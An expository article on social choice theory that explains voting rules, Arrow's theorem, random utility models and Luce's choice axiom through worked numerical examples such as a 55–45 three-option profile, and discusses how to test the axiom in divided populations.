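# Random utility models and Luce's choice axiom in social choice: aggregating heterogeneous rankings

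## Background: rankings, voting rules and random utility

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can reach one decision when its members disagree. In the standard setting, every member ranks the same options from best to worst, and a procedure turns the rankings into one collective ranking or one winner. Some elections work this way, as do many hiring committees, contest juries and websites that rank films from their users' lists.

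Random utility models come from psychology and economics, and they describe disagreement between rankings statistically. Each option has a score, random variation raises or lowers it for each person or occasion, and the person ranks the options by the resulting scores. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom adds the condition that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. Models that satisfy it are much easier to fit than most others, so an analyst with a few thousand rankings can estimate a score for each option and offer the options, sorted by score, as the group's ranking. Whether the group should accept that ranking is a separate question that depends partly on why people disagreed.

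### A profile with two plausible winners

Voting theorists call the full list of individuals' rankings a profile. Suppose 100 people rank three options: 55 of them rank A over B over C, and the other 45 rank B over C over A. Two old and well-defended voting rules give different winners for this profile.

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, compared options two at a time. An option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote is a Condorcet winner. Here, A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 100 to 0, so A is the Condorcet winner.

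Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda instead gave options points for their position in each ranking. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. A gets 2 × 55 = 110 points. B gets 55 from A's supporters and 2 × 45 = 90 from its own, for a total of 145. C gets 45, so B wins by 35 points.

| Option | First places | Against the others | Borda points | Borda score |
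|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | beats B 55–45, beats C 55–45 | 110 | 0.55 |
| B | 45 | loses to A 45–55, beats C 100–0 | 145 | 0.725 |
| C | 0 | loses to A 45–55, loses to B 0–100 | 45 | 0.225 |

The last column divides each option's points by 200, the maximum possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* shows that an option's Borda points equal the votes it collects across all its head-to-head contests, so the Borda score is the option's average share of wins against the other options, taken over all voters. B's 145 points are 45 votes against A plus 100 against C, and its unanimous win over C more than makes up for its narrow loss to A.

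B's win does not depend on Borda's exact weights either. If a first place earns one point and a second place earns *s*, A has 55 points and B has 45 + 55*s*, so B wins whenever *s* is above 2/11, or about 0.18. A wins when *s* is below that, as in plurality voting, where *s* = 0.

### Borda, Copeland and Kemeny

A voting rule is a procedure that takes any profile and returns a winner or a ranking, sometimes with ties. Three rules that need only the head-to-head counts are:

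- **Borda.** With *m* options, each voter gives *m* − 1 points to the first, *m* − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0. The rule orders the options by total points.
- **Copeland.** Count the head-to-head majority votes that each option wins, subtract the ones it loses, and order the options by the difference. In the 55–45 profile A has 2, B has 0 and C has −2.
- **Kemeny.** Take every possible ranking and count how many of the voters' pairwise preferences it agrees with. The ranking with the highest count wins. A over B over C agrees with 55 + 55 + 100 = 210 of the 300 preferences in the profile. B over A over C manages 200, B over C over A manages 190, and no ranking with C above B gets past 110.

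Copeland's and Kemeny's rules therefore both put A first, and they elect the Condorcet winner in every profile that has one. Kemeny's rule takes a lot of computation, though, because even ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

A Condorcet winner may not exist. If one voter ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The majority preference is cyclic even though each voter's ranking is coherent.

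It is unclear how much this matters in practice. If all rankings are equally likely, seven voters and five options produce a cycle 21.5% of the time, according to figures reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but nobody thinks real electorates look like that. Gerry Mackie's survey of the historical evidence found that cycles have typically not occurred in actual elections, and Michael Regenwetter and colleagues found that several supposedly irreconcilable rules agreed perfectly on real election data. The evidence on cycles is incomplete, because most elections don't record voters' views on every pair of options and researchers have to infer the missing comparisons.

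The best-known argument for electing B rather than A in cases of this kind also relies on cycles. In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, A beats B by 41 to 40 and also beats C, yet B wins the Borda count by 109 to 101. The mathematician Donald Saari noticed that 33 of those voters form balanced cycles, 30 running one way and three the other, and argued that such groups cancel out and should not affect the result. Of the 48 voters who remain, 28 prefer B to A and 20 prefer A to B. Defenders of the Condorcet winner reply that if a group elects B, a majority will want to replace B with A. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no rule can both always elect a Condorcet winner and let balanced cycles cancel. The 55–45 profile has no cycle to remove, because nobody ranks C first, so the case for B there has to rest on the size of the margins.

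In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a much more general result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out as a clash between five conditions. Suppose there are more than two options, and ask the following of a rule:

- it accepts every possible profile;
- it always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties but never a cycle;
- it puts one option above another whenever every voter does;
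- it has no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows;
- it satisfies Arrow's independence condition: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

No rule meets all five.

Pairwise majority voting satisfies the independence condition but can produce cycles, while Borda never produces a cycle but violates independence. If the 45 B-supporters move C from second place to last, so that they now rank B over A over C, A's score rises to 110 + 45 = 155 points while B's stays at 145. The collective order of A and B reverses, even though no voter has changed their ranking of A against B.

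It is tempting to defend Borda here. A voter who puts C between B and A perhaps minds A more than a voter who puts C last, and the position of C is then a clue to how strongly the voter feels. Arrow wanted no such clues. On Arrow's view there is no meaningful way to weigh the strength of one person's preference against another's, so the only usable information is the order itself. (Luce's axiom often goes by the same name as Arrow's condition, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it restricts the probabilities of choices and not voting rules.)

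### Random utility models

A random utility model treats the rankings in a profile as draws from a probability distribution. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, give the form with scores and noise. Option *j* has a fixed score θ<sub>j</sub>. Each person draws a value

X<sub>j</sub> = θ<sub>j</sub> + ζ<sub>j</sub>,

where the noise ζ<sub>j</sub> averages zero, and then ranks the options from the highest value to the lowest. The probability that a person reports A over B over C is the probability that X<sub>A</sub> > X<sub>B</sub> > X<sub>C</sub>. Since each person sorts a list of numbers, no individual can have cyclic preferences. The models in the literature differ mainly in the shape they give the noise.

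The general form drops the scores and allows any probability distribution over rankings. The chance of choosing an option from a menu is the total probability of the rankings that put it above everything else on the menu. For the 55–45 profile, this amounts to picking a voter at random. The choice from all three options is A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45. The choice between B and C is always B.

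With no restriction on the noise, the two forms are equivalent, because one can draw a ranking from any given distribution and assign values in that order. Independent noise reproduces the 55–45 profile exactly if B's value is always 2, C's is always 1, and A's is 3 with probability 0.55 and 0 with probability 0.45. The noise on A then takes only two values. Normal (bell-curve) noise can only approximate the profile, because it gives every ranking positive probability, including those with C above B, which none of the 100 voters holds.

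The idea goes back to experiments on perception. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered an observer who compares the same two specimens of handwriting many times and does not always prefer the same one. Thurstone supposed that the impression each specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next, and defined the scale so that these impressions follow a normal distribution. The law then converts proportions into distances:

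S<sub>1</sub> − S<sub>2</sub> = x<sub>12</sub> √(σ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> − 2rσ<sub>1</sub>σ<sub>2</sub>).

Here S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub> are the scale values, σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub> are the spreads of the two impressions, and r is their correlation. x<sub>12</sub> is the point on the normal curve that matches the observed proportion. It is zero for an even split and larger for a more lopsided one. In the simplest version, with equal spreads and no correlation, the distance between S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub> is 1.414 times x<sub>12</sub>, in units of the common spread.

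Thurstone also applied the law to a group in which each person judges each pair once. This requires an additional assumption, which Thurstone thought safe if the group "is not split in some curious way" for or against particular features of a specimen. The 55–45 profile is split in this way. Because 55% of voters prefer A to B and 55% prefer A to C, the law places B and C at the same point, about 0.18 units below A. But every voter ranks B above C, which requires an infinite distance between them, so no set of scale values fits the profile.

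Jacob Marschak brought Thurstone's idea into economics. In *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959, published in 1960), Block and Marschak studied the general form, in which a decision maker draws a ranking at random and chooses according to it. They asked which choice probabilities a distribution over rankings could produce. Daniel McFadden then turned the theory into a practical tool for economists. Writing in Access Magazine, McFadden attributed the probabilities to variation in tastes across a population. Within a few decades, the random term had been used to represent fluctuations in one person's perception, changes in one person's preferences, and fixed differences between people.

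### Error or taste

Those differences matter when the aim is a collective decision. Condorcet assumed that the options have a true ranking and that votes are noisy reports of it. This is the error reading. On the taste reading, voters want different things and there is no true ranking.

The error reading suits a jury deciding whether a defendant is guilty. The philosopher Joshua Cohen's account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires a standard of correctness that does not depend on the vote, and voters whose ballots express beliefs about that standard rather than personal preferences. More votes then provide more evidence. Suppose that A and B are the only options, that they are equally likely beforehand to be the better one, and that each voter independently identifies the better one with probability 0.55. A vote of 55 to 45 makes A about 7.4 times as likely as B to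 be the better option. At 5,500 to 4,500, the odds for A exceed 10<sup>87</sup> to 1, and the 4,500 dissenters are almost certainly wrong. On the taste reading, the larger vote gives a better estimate of how many people want A, but choosing A still leaves 4,500 voters without the option they want.

Rankings can sometimes be evidence against a version of the error reading. In Condorcet's model, each voter gets each pairwise comparison right with the same probability, independently of the others. The best-fitting true ranking for the 55–45 profile is the Kemeny ranking, A over B over C. It matches 210 of the 300 comparisons, which suggests a probability of about 0.7. About 30 voters should then have put C above B by mistake, but none did. The chance of that is 0.7<sup>100</sup>, or roughly 3 in 10<sup>16</sup>, so independent errors are not a believable explanation. Different tastes would explain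 the pattern, but so would a single false rumour about A that reached 45 of the voters, and we can't tell which from the ballots. The rankings of a real hiring committee probably reflect both error and taste, since members disagree about how good a candidate's work is and about what kind of colleague they want.

The same formula can serve both readings because it gives only the probability of each ranking, given the scores, and doesn't depend on where the variation comes from. An analyst who maximises the likelihood gets the same scores from the same ballots under either reading. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone wrote that the proportions in the law are "merely proportions of similar judgments", with no objective test of whether any of them is correct.

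The meaning of the scores does depend on the reading. On the error reading, they estimate the options' real quality, so if the model is right, sorting by score estimates the correct ranking, and more data should improve the estimate. On the taste reading, they summarise a population's preferences, and someone still has to decide what standard the group's choice should meet. That standard could be a fair procedure, as in Arrow's conditions, or the greatest total benefit, which requires the comparisons between people that Arrow rejected. Rankings alone don't show which option has the greatest total benefit. Suppose the values in the crude model above were real benefits, with B worth 2 to everybody and A worth 3 to 55 voters and 0 to the rest. A's average would be 1.65, so B would be the better choice. If A were worth 10 to its supporters instead, all 100 ballots would stay the same, but A's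 average would be 5.5 and A would be the better choice.

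## What Luce's choice axiom assumes, and which models satisfy it

The general random utility model can fit any profile because it allows any distribution over rankings. With ten options, that generality gives it 3,628,799 free probabilities, too many to estimate from a few thousand ballots. Luce's choice axiom, combined with one assumption about how people build a ranking, reduces this to nine free parameters. Luce proposed the axiom in the late 1950s as a condition on choices alone, without assuming that scores and noise produce them.

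### The axiom and the ratio formula

Write P(i, S) for the chance that a person picks option i from a menu S, and P(T, S) for the chance that the pick from S falls somewhere in a smaller menu T. The axiom is a product rule:

P(i, S) = P(i, T) × P(T, S), for every T inside S that contains i.

Suppose a diner chooses a fish dish from a long menu 40% of the time and, when offered only the fish dishes, picks sole 50% of the time. The axiom then requires the diner to choose sole from the full menu 20% of the time. The same rule applies to any subset of the menu, even an arbitrary one such as the dishes whose names begin with a vowel.

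To get the constant-odds form, take T to be just two options, i and j. The rule gives P(i, S) = P(i, T) × P(T, S), and the same for j, so dividing one equation by the other cancels the common factor:

P(i, S) / P(j, S) = P(i, {i, j}) / P(j, {i, j}).

The odds between i and j are the same in the large menu as in the pair. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) shows that the two forms are equivalent even when some probabilities are zero, as long as we ignore ratios of zero to zero.

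Now suppose that every probability is positive. Give each option a weight v<sub>i</sub> equal to its chance of winning from the full set of options. By constant odds, the probabilities in any smaller menu S stand in the same proportions as the weights, and they have to add up to 1. This leaves only one possibility:

P(i, S) = v<sub>i</sub> / (sum of the weights in S).

Conversely, if the formula holds, so does the axiom. P(i, T) × P(T, S) is v<sub>i</sub> divided by the total weight of T, times the total weight of T divided by the total weight of S. The weight of T cancels, leaving P(i, S). Only the ratios between weights matter, so multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the probabilities. With weights 6, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, people choose A from the full menu with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. If C is removed, A's probability rises to 2/3 and B's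 to 1/3, and the odds between them stay at two to one.

The logarithm of the weight serves as a score, θ<sub>i</sub> = log v<sub>i</sub>. In terms of scores the ratio formula is what economists call the multinomial logit model and what neuroscientists and computer scientists call softmax. For a pair it becomes

P(i, {i, j}) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>),

so the chance that i beats j is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between their scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for tournaments and other data that come in pairs. For A and B the difference is log 6 − log 3 = 0.693, which gives 2/3 again.

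Data on pairs alone can never contradict the axiom, because the only smaller menus within a pair are single options. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) points this out and also gives the condition that pairs must meet to fit the ratio formula. The chance that A beats B, times the chance that B beats C, times the chance that C beats A, must equal the product for the same cycle in reverse. If A, B and C have weights 6, 3 and 1, both products are 1/14.

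Real data usually cover some pairs and some larger menus, which makes the axiom's restrictions easy to miss. Suppose an experimenter has offered people only the menu {A, B, C} and the pairs {A, D}, {B, D} and {C, D}. No observed menu sits inside another, so the axiom cannot be applied directly. But if A beats D more often than B does, A must have the larger weight, and people should then pick A more often than B from the menu of three. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm turn this into a general test, using cycles of options in which neighbours share an observed menu. For each cycle, one multiplies the chances of picking each option from the menu it shares with the next, then does the same in the other direction. The data fit the ratio formula if and only if the two products agree for every cycle. (If some options never get picked from a menu, one leaves them out of that menu's cycles.) Their analysis also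 shows that two options' weights can be compared only if a chain of overlapping menus connects them. If one group of users has rated only silent films and another only musicals, no amount of such data can determine the weight of a silent film relative to a musical.

### From choices to rankings

A ranking contains more than a single choice, so the axiom needs an extra step before it can describe one. The Plackett–Luce model, named after Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett, builds a ranking from the top down. Choose the best option by the ratio formula, remove it, choose the best of the rest by the same formula, and repeat. With weights 6, 3 and 1, A comes first with probability 6/10 and B then beats C with probability 3/4, so the probability of A over B over C is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. For m options in the order 1, 2, …, m, the probability is

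v<sub>1</sub>/(v<sub>1</sub> + … + v<sub>m</sub>) × v<sub>2</sub>/(v<sub>2</sub> + … + v<sub>m</sub>) × … × v<sub>m−1</sub>/(v<sub>m−1</sub> + v<sub>m</sub>).

The extra assumption is that earlier stages affect later ones only by removing the options already placed. A person who has put A first chooses between B and C with the same probabilities as someone who had never seen A.

With three options, this assumption holds automatically if people have rankings and choose by them from every menu. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, uses the fact that A over B over C is the only ranking in which B beats C without being first overall. The probability of that ranking is therefore the chance that B beats C minus the chance that B is chosen from all three, or 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45, as before.

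With four options, choice probabilities can satisfy Luce's axiom even when the rankings don't follow the Plackett–Luce model, as a counterexample by Yellott shows. A version of it divides a population equally among 12 of the 24 possible rankings of A, B, C and D, chosen so that the order of the top two always determines the order of the bottom two. Some people rank A over B over C over D and others rank B over A over D over C, but nobody ranks A over B over D over C. Every option in a menu is then equally likely to be chosen, so Luce's axiom holds with equal weights. But the Plackett–Luce model with equal weights gives each of the 24 rankings a probability of 1/24, and half of them never occur in this population.

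The axiom can hold for choices even when the ranking model is wrong, so each needs its own test. Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo (1974), in *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige*, tested both the axiom and the ranking assumption by asking people to compare occupations in pairs or rank them by prestige. Anyone who fits the Plackett–Luce model should likewise check how well it fits whole rankings, not only first choices.

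### Why Gumbel noise gives the model

An example with buses shows how Luce's weights are connected to the scores-plus-noise form of a random utility model. Suppose buses on lines A, B and C arrive at random, independently of each other, at average rates of 6, 3 and 1 per hour, and we rank the lines by how soon their first bus comes. The waiting time T<sub>i</sub> for line i is exponential, so the chance of waiting longer than t hours is e<sup>−v<sub>i</sub>t</sup>, where v<sub>i</sub> is the line's rate.

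Line i comes first, at time t, if its bus arrives then and no other line's bus has arrived earlier. The probability density for this is v<sub>i</sub>e<sup>−v<sub>i</sub>t</sup> multiplied by e<sup>−v<sub>j</sub>t</sup> for every other line j, which equals v<sub>i</sub>e<sup>−Vt</sup>, where V is the sum of all the rates. Integrating over all t gives v<sub>i</sub>/V, which is the ratio formula, so line A comes first with probability 0.6.

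Exponential waiting times are also memoryless. If no B bus has come after ten minutes, the chance of waiting at least five more is the same as the chance of waiting at least five at the start, since e<sup>−v(s+t)</sup>/e<sup>−vs</sup> = e<sup>−vt</sup>. So when the first A bus arrives before B and C, the remaining waits for B and C have the same distributions as at the start, and B comes before C with probability 3/4. The same argument applies at every later stage, so the order of arrival follows the Plackett–Luce model exactly.

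It remains to turn waiting times into values. An exponential waiting time with rate v<sub>i</sub> is a waiting time E<sub>i</sub> with rate 1, divided by v<sub>i</sub>. Let the value of option i be

X<sub>i</sub> = −log T<sub>i</sub> = log v<sub>i</sub> − log E<sub>i</sub>.

The minus sign gives the earliest arrival the highest value, so sorting by X gives the same ranking as before. The value is now a score, log v<sub>i</sub>, plus noise, −log E<sub>i</sub>. The chance that this noise is at most x is the chance that E<sub>i</sub> is at least e<sup>−x</sup>, which is exp(−e<sup>−x</sup>). This is the Gumbel distribution, called the double exponential in older papers. It looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Its mean is about 0.577, and subtracting that from every option's value makes the noise average zero without changing any ranking.

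The result goes back to Holman and Marley in the 1960s. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) proves it for choices with the same exponential variables. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, so choices between pairs follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

For choices between pairs, Luce's model and Thurstone's model with normal noise make nearly the same predictions, so pairwise data are unlikely to be enough to choose between them. If A beats B with probability 2/3 and B beats C with probability 3/4, Luce's model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.857, and the simplest version of Thurstone's predicts 0.865. Luce included a table of similar comparisons in a 1959 monograph.

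### Whether any other noise would do

Yellott proved the converse in the same 1977 paper: within a fairly wide class of models, only Gumbel noise gives Luce's axiom. The theorem has four conditions:

- each option's value is a fixed score plus noise;
- the noise is independent across options and has the same distribution for all of them;
- the difference between two noise terms has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution over the whole number line, so that a small change in scores always changes the odds and no chance is ever exactly 0 or 1;
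- the menus include at least three options and all the pairs among them.

Under these conditions, a model whose scores can take any values produces exactly the choice probabilities that Luce's axiom allows if and only if its noise is Gumbel, up to a shift and a change of scale. A model with other noise can still satisfy the axiom for particular scores. If all the scores are equal, for instance, any noise that meets these conditions gives every option the same chance.

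Three options are necessary because choices from pairs depend on the noise only through the difference between two noise terms, and different noise distributions can give that difference the same distribution. For example, the mathematician R. G. Laha had constructed a distribution that is not Gumbel but has logistic differences. One of its defining formulas fills at least a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it, but it satisfies every other condition of the theorem.

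A third option adds the joint behaviour of two differences, and this is enough. The proof uses characteristic functions, which encode a probability distribution as a function of a number t. Let f be the characteristic function of Gumbel noise and g that of a rival. If the rival gives the same choices from menus of three, then

g(s) g(t) g(−s−t) = f(as) f(at) f(−as−at)

for some scale factor a and all s and t. The Gumbel function f is never zero, so one may divide by it. Writing h(t) for g(t)/f(at), the equation reduces to h(s) h(t) = h(s + t). The only solution that is a ratio of characteristic functions is h(t) = e<sup>ibt</sup>, and multiplying a characteristic function by that merely shifts the distribution by b. The rival was Gumbel noise all along.

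There are differently shaped noise distributions in this class that no choice experiment with three options can distinguish. Yellott had conjectured that three options would always be enough, but found a counterexample in a later paper. The Gumbel theorem still holds, because such counterexamples need a characteristic function that is zero somewhere, and the Gumbel distribution's is never zero.

Yellott's best argument for expecting Gumbel noise is about drinks. Suppose someone may take one item from a tray that holds a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the tray instead held a hundred identical copies of each drink, the chance that the person takes coffee should presumably be the same. This requirement follows from Luce's axiom and is much weaker than it, yet among models with independent noise of one common shape, only the Gumbel model meets it. The best of k independent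 Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single Gumbel draw moved up by log k, so offering k copies of each drink raises all three by the same amount and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. With normal noise, the best of k draws varies less as k grows, so differences in score matter more and the favourite drink becomes more likely to be chosen.

Relaxing the condition that values are scores plus noise allows more formulas for the values but adds no new distribution over rankings, provided the supply of options is unlimited. Dagsvik (2014), in *What independent random utility representations are equivalent to the IIA assumption?*, shows this for models that keep the values independent but let an option's weight affect the distribution of its value in any smooth way, not only by shifting it. (IIA stands for "independence of irrelevant alternatives", here Luce's version.) If an option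 of weight w competes with m options of weight 1, Luce's formula gives it a chance of w/(w + m) of being chosen. Because this must hold for every m, the distributions can be related in only one way. For example, the value of an option of weight 6 must have the same distribution as the best of six independent draws for an option of weight 1. Every model of this kind is the Gumbel model with its values on a different scale, and changing the scale leaves every ranking the same as long as it preserves the order of the values. Buses, for instance, are ranked the same by waiting time as by the logarithm of waiting time.

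The uniqueness of Gumbel noise depends on the noise terms being independent. Without independence, one can draw a ranking of three alternatives from the Plackett–Luce model and assign them utilities of 3, 2 and 1 in that order. The resulting choices satisfy Luce's axiom even though the utilities contain no Gumbel noise. A good fit is therefore no evidence that people's utilities contain Gumbel noise.

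### Best first or worst first

The Plackett–Luce model assumes that people rank from the top. A hiring committee may well work the other way, striking out the weakest candidate, then the weakest of those who remain, until one is left. A natural way to model this is to apply Luce's rule to the rejections, with inverse weights of 1/6 for A, 1/3 for B and 1 for C. The two procedures give the same probabilities when there are only two options, but different ones when there are all three. For example, when only A and B are left, the chance of rejecting B is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, which is the chance that A beats B in the original model.

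| Ranking | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | 0.450 | 0.444 |
| A over C over B | 0.150 | 0.190 |
| B over A over C | 0.257 | 0.222 |
| B over C over A | 0.043 | 0.083 |
| C over A over B | 0.067 | 0.032 |
| C over B over A | 0.033 | 0.028 |

In the worst-first model, C is last with probability 1/(1 + 1/3 + 1/6) = 0.667. In the best-first model, the probability is 0.707, which is the sum of two rows of the table. *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* (de Palma and Kilani, 2023) also derives a formula for this probability with any number of options. With three, it is 1 minus the probability that C beats A, minus the probability that C beats B, plus the probability that C beats both: 1 − 1/7 − 1/4 + 1/10 = 0.707.

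The worst-first model also breaks Luce's axiom for first choices. A ranks first with probability 0.635 and C with probability 0.060, odds of about 10.7 to 1, but the odds are 6 to 1 when A and C are the only options.

Perhaps some other weights would let both directions obey the axiom? Luce proved in 1959 that they can't, for models with scores and noise, unless all options are equally likely. Block and Marschak extended the result to rankings, and Yellott gives a short proof. Equal odds in pairs force the worst-first weights to be the inverses of the best-first ones. Now take the ranking i over j over k, write down its probability under each procedure, and set the two equal. Nearly everything cancels, and what remains is

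v<sub>j</sub><sup>2</sup> = v<sub>i</sub>v<sub>k</sub>.

The weight of the middle option has to be the geometric mean of the other two. The weights in the example, 6, 3 and 1, don't meet this condition, because 3 squared is 9 and 6 × 1 is 6. Each of the three options is in the middle of some ranking, so each weight has to be the geometric mean of the other two. For the largest weight, this is possible only if all three are equal. De Palma and Kilani reach the same conclusion without assuming independent stages. They show that if a distribution over rankings satisfies Luce's axiom both for picking the best option of every menu and for picking the worst, every option in a menu is equally likely to be picked.

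The shape of the noise explains this. Ranking from worst to best amounts to flipping the sign of every value. Normal noise is symmetric, so it keeps its shape after the flip, and Thurstone's model works equally well in both directions. Gumbel noise has its long tail on one side, so it is no longer Gumbel noise when flipped. Since only Gumbel noise gives Luce's axiom, the axiom cannot hold in both directions.

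The asymmetry and the disagreement are both mild. In a computer search, Yellott found that the two probabilities of a three-option ranking never differ by more than 0.05, and he thought such a gap would be practically impossible to detect in an experiment. That was reasonable for laboratory studies in 1980, but a gap of this size can be detected in a large collection of rankings. If the weights are known, the gap of 0.04 for A over C over B is about three and a half standard errors in a sample of 1,000.

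Yellott's 1977 paper also suggests a way for best and worst choices to both satisfy the axiom. When people look for the worst option, the scores change sign but the noise does not. This makes sense if people pick the best and worst options on separate occasions, with fresh noise each time. It does not help with a single ranking read from both ends, because the first and last places come from the same draw of the noise. An analyst with finished rankings usually does not know which end people started from, so it is probably sensible to fit the model in both directions and see whether the order of the options changes.

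### Luce, Arrow and "probabilistic rationality"

Luce's axiom and Arrow's independence condition both forbid some influence from third options, but Luce's axiom concerns what happens when the menu changes for one source of choices, whether a person or a population, while Arrow's condition concerns what happens when voters' rankings change and the options stay the same. When 45 voters moved C from second place to last and the Borda order of A and B reversed, C was available the whole time, so Luce's axiom did not apply. Arrow's condition does not apply if C withdraws and nobody changes a ballot. Requiring a group that decides by lottery to obey Luce's axiom is possible, but it is a further demand that doesn't follow from Arrow's condition.

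Luce nevertheless thought that the two were close. In a 1977 retrospective, quoted by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, he called the axiom "a canon of probabilistic rationality" and a natural probabilistic version of Arrow's principle. This is confusing partly because Arrow's name is attached to two principles. One is the condition on voting rules, and the other is a condition he worked on for a single chooser, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Under this axiom, if a menu shrinks but still contains some of the options a person might have chosen, those are exactly the options the person might choose from the smaller menu. For example, someone who might order either the sole or the trout, but never the steak, should not start ordering steak because the trout has run out.

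This is a condition on menus, like Luce's, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that the two fit together precisely. They drop the assumption that all probabilities are positive. Choice probabilities then satisfy Luce's axiom if and only if two things hold. The options with a positive chance obey the Weak Axiom, so they are the best ones on the menu according to some fixed preference. And the chances among those best options follow ordinary conditional probability when the menu shrinks:

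P(i, T) = P(i, S) / P(T, S).

One can picture a person who first throws out everything but the best options and then breaks the tie with Luce's weights.

The theorem makes sense of Luce's remark, but it offers less support than the word "rationality" suggests. With weights 6, 3 and 1, every option has a positive chance in every menu, so the Weak Axiom holds automatically, the fixed preference is complete indifference, and the weights only break ties. It is hard to see why a rational person who was indifferent would have to break ties at constant odds. The same problem arises in the usual applications of Luce's model, which assume positive probabilities throughout.

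At the other extreme is a person with a strict ranking who always picks the highest-ranked option available. Every choice probability is then 0 or 1, and Luce's axiom holds. The 100 voters in the 55–45 profile all choose this way, but their combined choices violate the axiom because the odds of A against C are 55 to 45 when only those two are available and 55 to 0 when B is also available.

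## Checking whether the axiom holds in a divided population

In the 55–45 profile, the population violates Luce's axiom even though each voter obeys it. Those voters always make the same choices, but the same violation can occur when each person's choices vary. Suppose a population has two equally large groups, and everyone chooses by Luce's ratio formula. The first group has weights (8, 1, 1) for A, B and C, and the second has weights (2, 9, 9).

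| Menu | Who chooses | A | B | C | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | first group | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 8 |
| A, B, C | second group | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.22 |
| A, B, C | everyone | 0.450 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 1.64 |
| A, B | first group | 0.889 | 0.111 | | 8 |
| A, B | second group | 0.182 | 0.818 | | 0.22 |
| A, B | everyone | 0.535 | 0.465 | | 1.15 |

Removing C leaves the odds of A over B unchanged within each group but lowers them from 1.64 to 1.15 in the population as a whole. This happens because 82% of the people who choose C from the full menu belong to the second group, and most of that group choose B when C is removed. Of C's 27.5 percentage points, B gets about 19 and A gets 8.5. Under Luce's axiom, A would have received 17 and reached 62% instead of 53.5%.

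### Debreu's objection

The economist Gerard Debreu raised a similar problem in a 1960 review of Luce's book. *Average choice* (Ahn, Echenique and Saito, 2015) describes his example, in which a listener chooses between a Debussy suite and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. Most later writers use a cab, a red bus and a blue bus instead.

Suppose a traveller who doesn't care about the colour of buses takes the cab half the time when the only alternative is a red bus. If a blue bus starts running on the same route, all three options should have equal weights, so Luce's formula reduces the cab's share to a third. Debreu argued that the traveller would first choose between cab and bus and then be indifferent between the buses, so the cab should keep its half and each bus should get a quarter. This doubles the odds of the cab over the red bus.

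A population in which half the people always take the cab and the other half pick a bus at random gives exactly Debreu's numbers. In the example with weights (8, 1, 1) and (2, 9, 9), B and C are like the two buses, but the effect is milder. They take support from each other because the same people like both. Options can be similar in this sense without looking alike. For example, two job candidates from different countries may compete for the same votes on a hiring committee because both are good teachers.

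Yellott's argument about the tray of drinks avoids this difficulty because every drink is copied the same number of times. In Debreu's example only one option is copied, which is more common with real menus.

### Comparing odds across menus

The most direct check is to offer some people the full menu and others a smaller one, then compare the odds of choosing one option over another when both are on both menus. The analyst should assign the menus at random. Otherwise, the odds may differ only because different kinds of people saw different menus. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, prove that if groups can differ in which menus they see, a mixture of groups that all obey the axiom can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of choices. Such a mixture can be built from groups that each see only one menu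 and nearly always pick the same option from it, since each of these groups obeys the axiom.

Estimated odds are also rather unstable. If n people choose from a menu, and x and y have probabilities p<sub>x</sub> and p<sub>y</sub>, the variance of the estimated odds of x over y is approximately

(p<sub>x</sub> / (n p<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>)) × (1 + p<sub>x</sub>/p<sub>y</sub>).

For the two-group population, an experimenter therefore needs about 700 people per menu, or 1,400 in all, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the fall from 1.64 to 1.15 at the usual 5% level. The odds are much harder to estimate when one option is unpopular. If 90% of people choose x and 1% choose y, the true odds are 90, but a sample of 1,000 estimates them with a standard error of about 29. Ahn and colleagues therefore argue for testing the model with average choices, whose variance stays bounded. Luce had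 already roughly estimated in 1959 that a reliable test would take several thousand observations, and proposed getting them from psychophysical experiments, in which one person can make many quick judgements of sounds or lights.

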